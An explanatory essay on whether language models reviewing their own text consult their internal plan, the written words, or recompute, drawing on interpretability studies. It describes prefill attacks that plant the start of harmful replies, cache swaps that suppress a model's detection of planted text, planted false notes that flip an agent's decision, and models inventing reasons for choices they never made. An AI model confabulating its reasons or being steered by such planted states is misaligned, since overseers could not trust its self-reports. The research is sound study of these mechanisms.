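# Whether a language model checking its own output reads what it wrote or what it meant to write

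## What a model can consult when it reviews its own text

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Users and developers often ask a model to review its answer, and models that reason at length before answering check their own work unprompted. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of the structure of such reasoning, found an average of about 19 checks of a recent step and about 6 checks of a complete answer per reasoning trace.

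How useful a check is depends on what the model consults, because different methods miss different errors. The model could read the words it wrote, draw on the internal prediction it had formed before writing them, or work the problem again and see whether the answers agree. In ordinary cases all three methods lead to the same result, so they are hard to tell apart from outside.

The worry comes from human writing, where people overlook mistakes in their own drafts. The usual explanation is that they know what they meant, so they see the intended word instead of the one on the page. In experiments, people who spent half an hour writing an essay and proofread it twenty minutes later found fewer errors in it than in a stranger's essay. But people who first studied an error-free copy of the stranger's essay proofread it better than people who hadn't seen it before. This complicates the explanation,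 because knowing what a text should say can evidently help a proofreader. When psychologists repeated the comparison with two weeks between writing and proofreading, they attributed the writers' handicap to extreme familiarity with the text, and probably not to anything special about having written it.

Whether a language model is in a similar position depends on how it generates text, and specifically on whether "what it meant" is still available to it during review.

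### Writing a token, and what the model keeps

At each step, the model uses all the text so far (the prompt, the earlier turns and its own reply up to that point) to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, then either draws a token according to those probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). The model receives the chosen token only as part of the input to its next run. If the sampler draws an unlikely token, the text differs from what the model predicted as most likely.

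A model's *plan*, or *prior intent*, is its internal prediction of what it will say, computed before it writes the words. Neither term implies anything about consciousness. In the narrowest sense, the plan is the set of probabilities for the next token. Models also predict further ahead. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, largely settles on the topic of a reply before writing the first word.

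Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer builds a long list of numbers, called the state, and refines it through dozens of layers. Information moves between positions through attention. In each layer, the model uses the state at each position to compute two shorter lists, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value is the content filed under it. For a later position, the model computes a query q, scores it against each available key k, and averages the values, weighting each in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the key.

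The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them and reads them back for each new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and the keys and values in it are the *cached states*. They take up a lot of memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 4-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs 136 kilobytes per token.

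A language model predicts each word at the position before it, and the word itself enters as input one position later. When the model reviews its text, later tokens can attend to both positions and pick up what the model was about to write as well as what the text contains.

### Reading, consulting and recomputing

A model that reviews by **reading** attends to the positions of the written words, recovers the words, and judges them as it would judge anyone else's. This is enough to catch a misspelling or a contradiction between two paragraphs, but it works less well on errors that aren't apparent from the text. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's solutions to problems with known answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much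 stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, while weak ones contradict themselves.

In **consulting**, the model draws on states that came before the words and hold its plan. Other readers of the text have no access to these states. Lindsey (2026) raises the possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, when asking how Anthropic's Claude models can tell their own words from a *prefill*, which is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn. The model might look up its earlier prediction, or it might ignore that prediction and work out from the raw input what it would have said. Lindsey adds that there is a spectrum between the two, since attention can reach states at any stage between raw input and finished prediction.

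**Recomputing** means working out the answer again. The model can do this silently while processing the review request, or it can write out a second solution. Zhou and colleagues found that their verifiers tended to write their own reference solution and compare the answer with it. When a verifier rejected a correct answer on a hard problem, 39.1% of the time its own reference solution contained a mistake that was involved in the rejection.

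A model reads its earlier text through cached states, because attention has no other channel to earlier tokens, so evidence that a check uses those states doesn't show that it consults the plan. The states also contain a lot of information about the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, different prompts lead to different states at the last token, so that state in principle determines every word before it. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, worked backwards from the final-layer states of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and in their most thorough setting recovered 97.5% of ten-token snippets exactly. An experiment that shows a check depends on some stored state still has to show that the plan in that state, and not the wording, makes the difference.

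### What survives when the conversation is gone

In these models attention runs backwards only. A position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. With fixed weights, the state at position t is therefore a function of the tokens up to t and of nothing else:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

Later text cannot revise the plan, because the states computed before a token is sampled stay the same whichever token is drawn. The plan also doesn't need to be saved. If the same model receives the full transcript a week later, on another machine with an empty cache, it computes the same states at the same positions, including the plan. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where they pasted the model's earlier answers into a new prompt and treated the resulting states as those that generation would have produced. Qasim and colleagues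 tested the principle directly on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They removed the cache, recomputed everything, and got the same 30 tokens each time under greedy decoding.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, and the two runs produced different text every time. Rounding caused the difference. In 16-bit arithmetic, the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and the two methods add in different orders. The differences in the text disappeared at 32-bit precision. The exact match that Qasim and colleagues report assumes that the order of operations stays the same, which may be why the two papers disagree. The effect is minor for present purposes, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied candidates the model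 picks but won't change a confident prediction.

If a user copies an answer into a new conversation and asks for a check, the model computes different states for the answer's tokens because they now follow different text. A request to proofread has replaced the question just before the answer, and nothing at that position predicts the answer. *Same-session review* takes place in the conversation that produced the text, with the prompt and earlier turns still present. In *fresh-session review*, the same model checks the text in a new conversation without that history. The model can read the text in both cases, but it can consult the original plan only in the same session. In a fresh session, it can recompute as far as the text reveals what the question was.

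In practice, same-session and fresh-session review are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A model that reads its own essay in a fresh session forms new predictions as it goes. By the tenth paragraph, the previous nine supply much of the context that the prompt once did, so the new predictions may be close to the original ones. Pasting in the question along with the answer restores the information but not the exact states, because different text comes before it. If a service removes the model's hidden reasoning from the transcript between turns, a review in the next turn is same-session to the user, but the states that the model computed over that reasoning are gone.

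### Measuring a departure from the plan

The standard measure of how far a token departs from the prediction is its *surprisal*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token before seeing it:

S(xₜ) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.02. "Canberra" would have a surprisal of −ln 0.9, about 0.1 nats. If the sampler draws "Sydney", the surprisal is −ln 0.02, about 3.9 nats. At the standard setting this happens in one run out of fifty. Greedy decoding would never produce it, and a sampler that favours likely tokens more strongly produces it less often. (At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the figure is roughly one in 2,000.)

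High surprisal alone doesn't mean that anything went wrong. Suppose a model is naming a character in a story and gives fifty names a probability of 0.02 each. Whichever name comes up has a surprisal of 3.9 nats, the same as "Sydney", but no plan has failed, because the model had not settled on a name. The two cases differ in entropy, the average surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply. For the fifty names, the entropy is also 3.9 nats, so the excess of surprisal over entropy is zero. For the capital, if eight other words share the remaining probability equally, the entropy is about 0.5 nats and the surprisal of "Sydney" exceeds it by 3.4. Asvin G. and Lindsey use a measure of this kind, which divides the excess by the entropy.

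If the model is then asked to check the sentence in the same session, it can find the mismatch by consulting its earlier state at "is", which favoured "Canberra", or by recomputing the capital of Australia. A fresh session would most likely catch the error too, since the sentence itself makes the question clear. A correct verdict on "Sydney" therefore doesn't show how the model reached it. To find out, an experimenter has to change either the plan or the words while keeping the other fixed. Prefills change the words, and Lindsey combined them with direct changes to the earlier states.

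### Slips and planned errors

"Sydney" in this example is a *slip*, an error in which the written text departs from the model's plan. A different model might have learned the wrong capital and assign probability 0.9 to "Sydney" and 0.02 to "Canberra". If it writes "Sydney", with a surprisal of 0.1 nats, it makes a *planned error*, in which the text matches the plan but the plan is wrong. The same model will occasionally sample "Canberra" and be right by accident.

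| | Text is right | Text is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text matches the plan** | Correct as planned. Comparison finds no mismatch and rightly passes it. | Planned error. Comparison finds no mismatch and wrongly passes it. |
| **Text departs from the plan** | Lucky departure. Comparison finds a mismatch and wrongly flags it. | Slip. Comparison finds a mismatch and rightly flags it. |

A check that only compares the text with the plan can't catch a planned error, because the two agree. After a lucky departure, where the model planned a wrong answer but wrote the right one, "correcting" the text back to the plan introduces an error. After a slip, going back to the plan repairs the text only if the plan was right. In ordinary prose, many departures are harmless changes of wording, such as "large" where "big" was more likely, so a check that reacted to every unlikely token would raise many false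 alarms.

The usefulness of comparing a model's text with its plan depends on how many of its errors are departures from that plan. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with one word each, plans the right word for 900 of them, and departs from its plan 2% of the time, whether the plan is right or wrong. It makes 18 errors by departing from right plans and 98 by following wrong ones. It also departs from two wrong plans, and one of those answers happens to be right. A perfect comparison flags the 20 departures, which include 19 of the 117 wrong answers and one right answer. Under greedy decoding, with the same plans, the comparison flags nothing and 100 errors remain. A model that is often wrong but seldom departs from its plan will therefore gain little from this check.

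Recomputing has a better chance of catching planned errors, since a second attempt may take another path or use more reasoning. But it runs on the same weights, which still contain whatever produced the mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which AI agents wrote engineering simulations, tested them, and submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of the runs (28.5%), the code and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an assumption that the agent had never validated. In one task on how a material hardens under load, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and built the same misreading into the expected test results.

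A model can favor its own wrong answers even when it reviews them in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, had six models judge wrong answers from all six, each in a fresh context and without being told which model had written the answer. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency and for how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. The original plan cannot explain this, because the judging session lacked the history needed to rebuild it. A more likely explanation is that the same weights produced and judged the answer, so the judge may repeat the mistake when it recomputes the answer, or may find its own kind of wrong answer more plausible.

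## How plans and conclusions are stored before they are written down

A model can check its text against a plan only if the plan covers more than the next token and stays available when the model processes later tokens. Many models form such plans. In some of them, though, researchers can find the plan in a stored state that the model then makes little use of.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

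Meta released Llama-3.1-70B in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to answer as an assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared the two on eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other specified a topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 replies to each open prompt from each version and recorded the topics. For all eight open prompts, the instruct version's replies covered fewer topics than the base version's, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

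If a model answers the same prompt 50 times, it starts each reply from the same state. If most of the replies are about one food, that state must already favor it, even when a reply opens with other words. This counts as a plan, although tallying the replies can't show how the model stores it.

To go against the plan, Asvin G. and Lindsey then started the reply with a few words on the fixed topic, such as "Haggis is", and let the model continue. The instruct model's later predictions had higher entropy when these words followed the open prompt than when they followed the request to describe haggis, again in all eight domains. The base model showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the instruct model's entropy was higher because the words conflicted with a topic it had already chosen, rather than because the open prompt leaves more room for what comes next. Patching the cached states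 of the user's prompt could also change the model's answer about whether someone had prefilled its reply, which suggests that part of the plan is stored there. The evidence is limited, however, to eight prompt pairs and one model.

### Reading an answer's features from the prompt

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for information about a model's whole answer in its internal states before it writes the first token. They saved these states, let the model write its answer by greedy decoding, and trained a probe (a small separate network) to predict a property of the answer from the saved states alone. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the base versions of those models.

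Dong and colleagues' probes did better than chance on all six properties tested, including the length of the answer, the number of steps in a mathematics solution and the animal that a story would introduce. In one task the model had to explain its reasoning and then pick from five options, and the probe could often predict the model's choice before the explanation began. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately. When the researchers applied probes at different points in an answer, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end.

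When the models were prompted to estimate the length of their answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The probes were far more accurate than either. The comparison favors the probes a little, because asking for an estimate changes the prompt and may change the answer that follows. Still, it suggests that a model's states can contain information that the model can't use when it writes about itself.

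Dong and colleagues did not test whether the features they found affect what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling such findings planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which involves no planning. For them, planning requires a representation that causes the model to write a particular later word and shapes the words before it. Their simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". Features for "accountant" are already active at that point, and switching them off makes "an" less likely. The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a".

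Self-review doesn't require everything in this definition. A stored prediction of "accountant" would be useful for checking the finished sentence even if it had no influence on the choice of "a" or "an". But the model has to be able to use the prediction when it processes later tokens, and a successful probe doesn't show that it can.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known causal evidence comes from rhyming couplets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising the second line, where the model writes word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end, from planning it, where the model chooses the rhyme first and builds the line toward it.

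In 2025, interpretability researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools missed some plans.

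Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They had trained one copy of the model to describe internal states in English and another to turn the descriptions back into states. The description of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into states, and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

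The evidence for open models is mixed. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push the second line toward a different rhyme, they added a vector to the state of a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the vector and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

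Their results don't quite establish this. For each model, they used whichever position gave the largest effect, either the line break or the last word before it, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the model's state at that word may do much the same as changing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvises would respond to that too.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the line break and the rhyme word separately by replacing the model's state at one position with its state from a run on a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a replacement at the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect at any layer, while a replacement at the rhyme word worked throughout. Yet probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break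 in all three models. Hanna and Ameisen also found that Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore have information about the rhyme at the line break but go back to the original word when they need the rhyme. Similarly, a model reviewing its own output might have its plan in the cache and still base its verdict on something else.

### Secret choices

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B can choose an option without writing it down and remember the choice. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which option it had chosen. Shkolnikov measured the probability of each possible answer and found it spread over the ten options.

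The models reliably kept a secret when it was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they put about 99.9% of the probability on 8. In another version, the sampler picked an option and Shkolnikov placed that choice in the transcript. The models' later answers followed it in about 99% of cases.

The first result follows because identical tokens produce identical states. Suppose a user plays the game a hundred times, and the transcripts are identical up to "DONE". The states up to that point are then identical too. If the model later answers 3 in one game and 7 in another, those states can't have held a 3 in the first and a 7 in the second. The difference came from sampling the answer. Greedy decoding would give the same number every time, but this would only show which option the model ranks highest after reading the question.

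A model could still have a strong favorite that is the same in every game, which is roughly what happens when the instruct version of Llama-3.1-70B is asked to think of a food. The topic experiment and the secret-choice experiment are consistent if a plan is a set of probabilities, which may be concentrated on one option or spread over many. When they are spread out, the model has no particular choice until it writes a token that determines one. That token can be in the model's hidden reasoning, as long as the reasoning stays in the transcript.

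*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a longer test in which the model hosts a game of Hangman. It is supposed to choose a word privately, then answers guesses about letters and later has to confirm or reveal the word. The paper argues that language agents need a private working memory for such tasks.

A model reviewing its own output will therefore answer a question such as "What did you mean to write here?" even if it had no definite intention. Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option, and their explanations fitted whichever option the sampler had picked.

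### Conclusions stored on later tokens

Models also store conclusions they have drawn from the text so far. The most detailed evidence comes from Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*. "Prefill" here means the pass in which the model processes the prompt and fills the cache, not text placed in the model's turn.

Li wanted a way to update a long prompt with little computation when a single fact in it changes. In the main example, the model acts as a customer-support agent. A line near the top of the prompt lists the customer's role as "verified_admin". A rule further down requires the agent to carry out refunds for such customers, but to escalate the case if the role is "suspended_user". About thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a refund request follow. The model has to name its next action.

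Li changed the role to "suspended_user" and compared four versions of the cache:

- **Stale:** all the keys and values come from the old prompt.
- **Fact only:** Li recomputes the keys and values of the role itself, two tokens out of about 958, and leaves the rest as they were.
- **Everything after the fact:** Li recomputes all the later tokens.
- **Clean run:** the model processes the new prompt from scratch.

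The measure is how much of the change in the decision each version recovers. If d is the strength of the model's preference for the new action, then

recovery = (d − d_stale) / (d_clean − d_stale)

A recovery of 0 means the model behaves as if nothing had changed, and 1 means it behaves as it would with the new prompt. Refreshing only the fact gave a recovery of −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, while recomputing everything after it gave 1.0.

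Li's explanation is that the model had already applied the rule while it was processing the prompt. Tokens after the role attended to "verified_admin", and some of them now hold the conclusion that the refund can go ahead, which Li calls a "note". When the model decides, it attends to those tokens and barely to the role, so refreshing the role makes no difference. In a typical case, the most influential positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the tokens of the final instruction. Line breaks and section breaks can also hold notes.

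Li tested whether a few positions carry the conclusion by replacing the states of the eight most influential later tokens with those from a run that reached the opposite conclusion. For comparison, Li did the same with eight random later tokens.

| Model | Recovery from the changed fact only | From the eight most influential later tokens | From eight random later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | near 0 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
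| Qwen3-4B | near 0 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.028 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.137 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The last two models were tested on a different task, about canceling orders, where eight random tokens recovered about half of the decision. The evidence that a few special tokens hold the conclusion is therefore much stronger for the first three models. Li also says the fact itself accounts for under 1% of the decision, but this isn't true for Mistral-7B.

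### Conclusions or copies?

Li tested whether the later tokens store the decision itself or only copies of the role, which the model would then compare with the rule when it decides. Li kept the role fixed and changed one word in the rule, so that the rule applied to a different role and the correct action flipped. Transplanting the later tokens carried over the whole flipped decision (recovery between 0.998 and 1.009 on three models), while transplanting only the changed word carried over none of it.

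This shows that the later tokens hold more than a copy of the role, since the role was the same in both prompts. It doesn't fully show that they hold a conclusion, because they could hold copies of both the role and the changed word, which the model could then combine at the end.

In a more telling experiment, Li varied the role and the word in the rule together, so that neither alone determined the right action, and averaged the states separately for the two conclusions. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's internal space that tracks the conclusion rather than the role or the word. Adding this direction to the state of one later token in Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller in Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07), and close to zero in Qwen3-8B. This is causal evidence for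 a stored conclusion, but a single direction at a single token accounts for only part of the decision.

The timing is also consistent with this. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes could read the conclusion from the later tokens about a third of the way through the layers, but the model's preference at the final position settled only about three quarters of the way through.

Li then planted false notes by replacing the later tokens with those from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. The role and everything before it were unchanged and still implied the original action. The models' decisions matched the false notes, with recoveries between 0.98 and 1.02 on five models. In a related test on four models, replacing only the most important later tokens produced 68% to 82% of the change in the decision, and replacing all the other later tokens produced 18% to 32%.

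The effect of refreshing a fact depends on how the model has to use it. Refreshing the fact alone still did almost nothing when the decision took two steps of inference, or when the prompt was worded as ordinary conversation. When the model only had to repeat an attribute from the prompt, refreshing that attribute recovered 0.25 to 0.63. The effect also depends on the model and setting. In Llama-3.1-70B, refreshing the fact alone recovered 0.55 when the fact was part of a user profile that Li had processed separately and inserted into the prompt.

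### What written reasoning changes

All the results so far concern models that answered directly. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, refreshing the fact alone fully recovered the decision (1.00, against 0.00 for the same edit without reasoning). In one recorded example, the model went back to the customer's role in its reasoning, found "suspended_user" and escalated the case. The reasoning took 926 tokens, compared with 249 when the model processed the new prompt from scratch. The model had to redo in writing what it would otherwise have done while processing the prompt.

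Reasoning helps because it produces new tokens that can attend to the refreshed fact. Once the model has written the fact down again, later tokens can also attend to the new copy. This works only if the reasoning returns to the fact. In a test with facts from a user's profile, the same edit led to the right decision 92% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and 99% on Qwen3-4B, but it was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B.

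A short correction at the end of the prompt also worked, even without written reasoning. On eight tasks with Qwen3-8B, a line that gave the new value and said the old one was out of date always led to the right action. Restating the new value alone did about as well. When the line instead told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, the probability of the right action fell to 0.81. For this kind of error, giving the model the correct fact seems to work better than telling it to think again.

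### From the prompt to the model's own answer

In all of these experiments, the altered fact was in the prompt. Li did not alter a model's own answer or ask a model to review one, so applying the results to self-review is an inference.

The main argument that a model could judge its answer from stored conclusions is that it reads the answer through the same cache as the prompt. Suppose a model writes that a project will cost $340,000, then spends two paragraphs on whether the client can afford it. The cache entries for those paragraphs may hold conclusions based on the figure, and a quick verdict on the answer could rely on them without much attention to the figure. Separate evidence suggests that models store an evaluation of an answer just after it ends.

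Li's edits left a new fact followed by states computed from the old one, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. In an unedited answer, a figure and the conclusions drawn from it come from the same run, so if the figure is wrong, the conclusions are likely to be wrong in the same way. If a user changes the figure and sends the text back, standard software recomputes all the states after the change.

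The order of the text also differs. In Li's prompts, the rule that turned the fact into a decision was already there when the model processed most of the later tokens. A request for review arrives only after the answer, so the model may not yet have reached any conclusion about what the request asks. If the inference holds, a one-word verdict should depend more on stored conclusions than a review does when the model writes out its reasoning and goes back to the figures.

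## How a model compares its output with its stored plan

If a model consults its plan when it reviews a text, changing the plan should change its judgment even when the text stays the same. Lindsey tested this by asking Claude models about words they hadn't chosen and altering their earlier internal states. The results are the best evidence so far that a model sometimes checks its output against something it computed before writing.

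### Asking whether a word was an accident

The user asks the model what word it thinks about when it reads a line, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and tells it to answer immediately. Instead of letting the model reply, Lindsey fills its turn with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude models typically answer that it was an accident.

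This answer proves little by itself, because anyone reading the exchange could see that bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. Models also disown text for reasons unrelated to a plan. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced ten open models to begin harmful replies and then asked them the same question. The models that disowned the replies mostly cited safety. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that style mainly affects whether models flag planted text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affects whether they turn away from it.

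Lindsey therefore changed the model's states at the sentence, before the planted word. To represent "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread, the resulting vector is a reasonable imitation of a plan to say the word. Lindsey added it to the states of the sentence's tokens, trying different layers and five strengths. The transcript stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now more often answered that it had meant to say "bread".

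Lindsey measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model disowns the word, using 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. Lindsey did not count a reply as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then backed away from the claim.

| Concept added | Where | Apology rate in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | High |
| The planted word | On the sentence, before the word | Clearly lower, for a range of layers around the middle |
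| A random other word | On the sentence, before the word | Higher than with the planted word's concept |
| The planted word | On the question, after the word | No similar reduction |

### What the controls rule out

The injection shouldn't affect a model that recomputes its answer from the text, because the sentence still has the same words, and a vector added in a middle layer doesn't change the layers below it. To check whether the vector made the model misread the sentence as being about bread, Lindsey asked it to copy out the sentence under the same injection. At moderate strengths, it could still do so word for word.

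The random-word control tests whether any disturbance makes the model more willing to claim a word. Injecting the concept after the prefill, at the question, tests whether the model claims "bread" simply because bread is active in its states when it answers. If that were enough, the later injection should also make the model claim the word. It didn't, so the model's verdict seems to depend on whether the states before the word fit the word.

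It is less clear which of those states matter. Lindsey altered the model's states for the sentence, but the model predicts its reply slightly later, at the end of the prompt. That prediction changes too, because it draws on the altered sentence through attention. In a related experiment, Lindsey used the same prompt and injection but let the model answer freely, and it often named a word related to the injected concept, so the injection changes what the model would say. When the model later claims "bread", it could be consulting its earlier prediction or working out its answer again from the altered, half-processed sentence. Both use stored states and not just the text, but only the first consults the plan in the narrow sense. Altering only the states at the last token of the prompt would help to separate them.

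In Opus 4.1, injection changed the verdict most when applied slightly more than halfway through the model. An injection about two thirds of the way through, at the layer that worked best in the experiment with free answers, did not change the verdict. This is odd if the model checks the word against its finished prediction, because the later injection clearly affects that prediction.

The way attention works suggests an explanation. In any layer, a position can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. If the model compares the word with its earlier states around the middle layers, a concept added two thirds of the way through the layers would come too late to affect the comparison, which would use an unfinished version of the plan. Lindsey concludes only that different kinds of introspection rely on different mechanisms.

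### A possible mechanism

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which calculate attention separately and in parallel. Lindsey proposes that "concordance heads", which interpretability researchers had described earlier, could make the comparison. The query would represent the word in the model's turn, and the key would represent the word that the earlier states were leading to. If the two match, q·k is large and the head attends strongly to the earlier position; otherwise it attends weakly. Later layers could use this difference to choose between "I meant it" and "it was an accident".

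This is a hypothesis, and Lindsey did not search for such heads in the prefill experiment. Training could plausibly produce them, because knowing whether the last few words were likely helps a model predict the next ones. The comparison is also useful in chat models, because attackers often plant the start of a harmful reply, and a model that detects this can abandon the reply.

### Which models do it, and how they explain themselves

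Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. The small effects may be due to chance, because Lindsey reports each model's largest reduction in apologies over all layers and injection strengths, and the largest of many noisy measurements will often be above zero even when there is no effect. Lindsey partly compensates by measuring the reduction from whichever baseline had fewer apologies, no injection or injection of a random concept. All nine models predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results provide little evidence of how strong the effect is in current models.

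When Opus 4.1 claimed a planted word, it also explained why the word had come to mind. In one transcript it confidently gave a plausible explanation. In the "bread" transcript it offered a strange connection between the word and the sentence, then retreated from it. Neither explanation can be right, because the experimenter supplied the word and the injection made the model willing to claim it. Shkolnikov's models likewise gave reasons for choices that the sampler had made. A model's judgment of its own text can therefore depend on its earlier states even when its account of those states is invented.

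### Swapping the stored request

Injected vectors do not occur in ordinary use. Asvin G. and Lindsey used states that a model had computed itself. They tested the instruct version of Llama-3.1-70B on the eight pairs of open and fixed prompts from their topic experiment, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". In a system prompt, they told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, analyze its answer for signs of this, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

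The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the cached keys and values of one with those of the other. They did this in two directions:

- **Causing a false detection.** The model answered the open prompt freely, perhaps choosing pizza, and without the swap it correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the cached request with the one about haggis. In all eight domains, the model wrongly reported a prefill for at least one choice of when the swap took effect. When it took effect from the first token of the reply, this happened in five of the eight.
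- **Suppressing a true detection.** The researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after the open prompt, and the model correctly flagged it. They then swapped in the cached request about haggis. They used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four.

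The swap could change the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, as the model began its analysis. By then the model had computed every state in the answer from the original request, and the swap left those states unchanged. So the model can't simply have reached a verdict while writing and recalled it later. It went back to the stored request when it had to give a verdict. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with the request only when it needs to.

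They interpret the cached states of "Describe haggis" as holding the model's intended topic, but those states also hold the request itself. After the first kind of swap, the model has an answer about pizza and a stored request for haggis. It could report a prefill because the two don't match, without consulting any plan. After the second kind, "Haggis is" becomes a natural way to begin the answer, so the model would have no reason to flag it. A model with no stored plan could therefore produce both results.

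This objection doesn't explain why the model detected prefills before any swap. Haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food", so the model can't have flagged it for failing to follow the request. It may have consulted a plan to write about another food, or worked out from scratch what it would have chosen. It may also have noticed the style, since the system prompt had told it to look for unnatural phrasing. In one transcript without a prefill, Llama opened by naming "the concept I've chosen", which sounds quite different from "Haggis is".

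Lindsey's injection experiment is stronger on this point because the request stays the same, but the cache experiment uses realistic states and covers answers of normal length. Neither isolates a natural plan from everything else in the cache, but together they make it hard to believe that these models judge their output from its wording alone.

### A reaction without a question

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models respond differently to their own text even when nobody asks them about it. They had five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions. Each model then processed all five sets of answers, and the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model was most confident, with the lowest average entropy, on its own answers. This can't be because one model writes especially predictable text, since all five models would then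 have been most confident on that model's answers.

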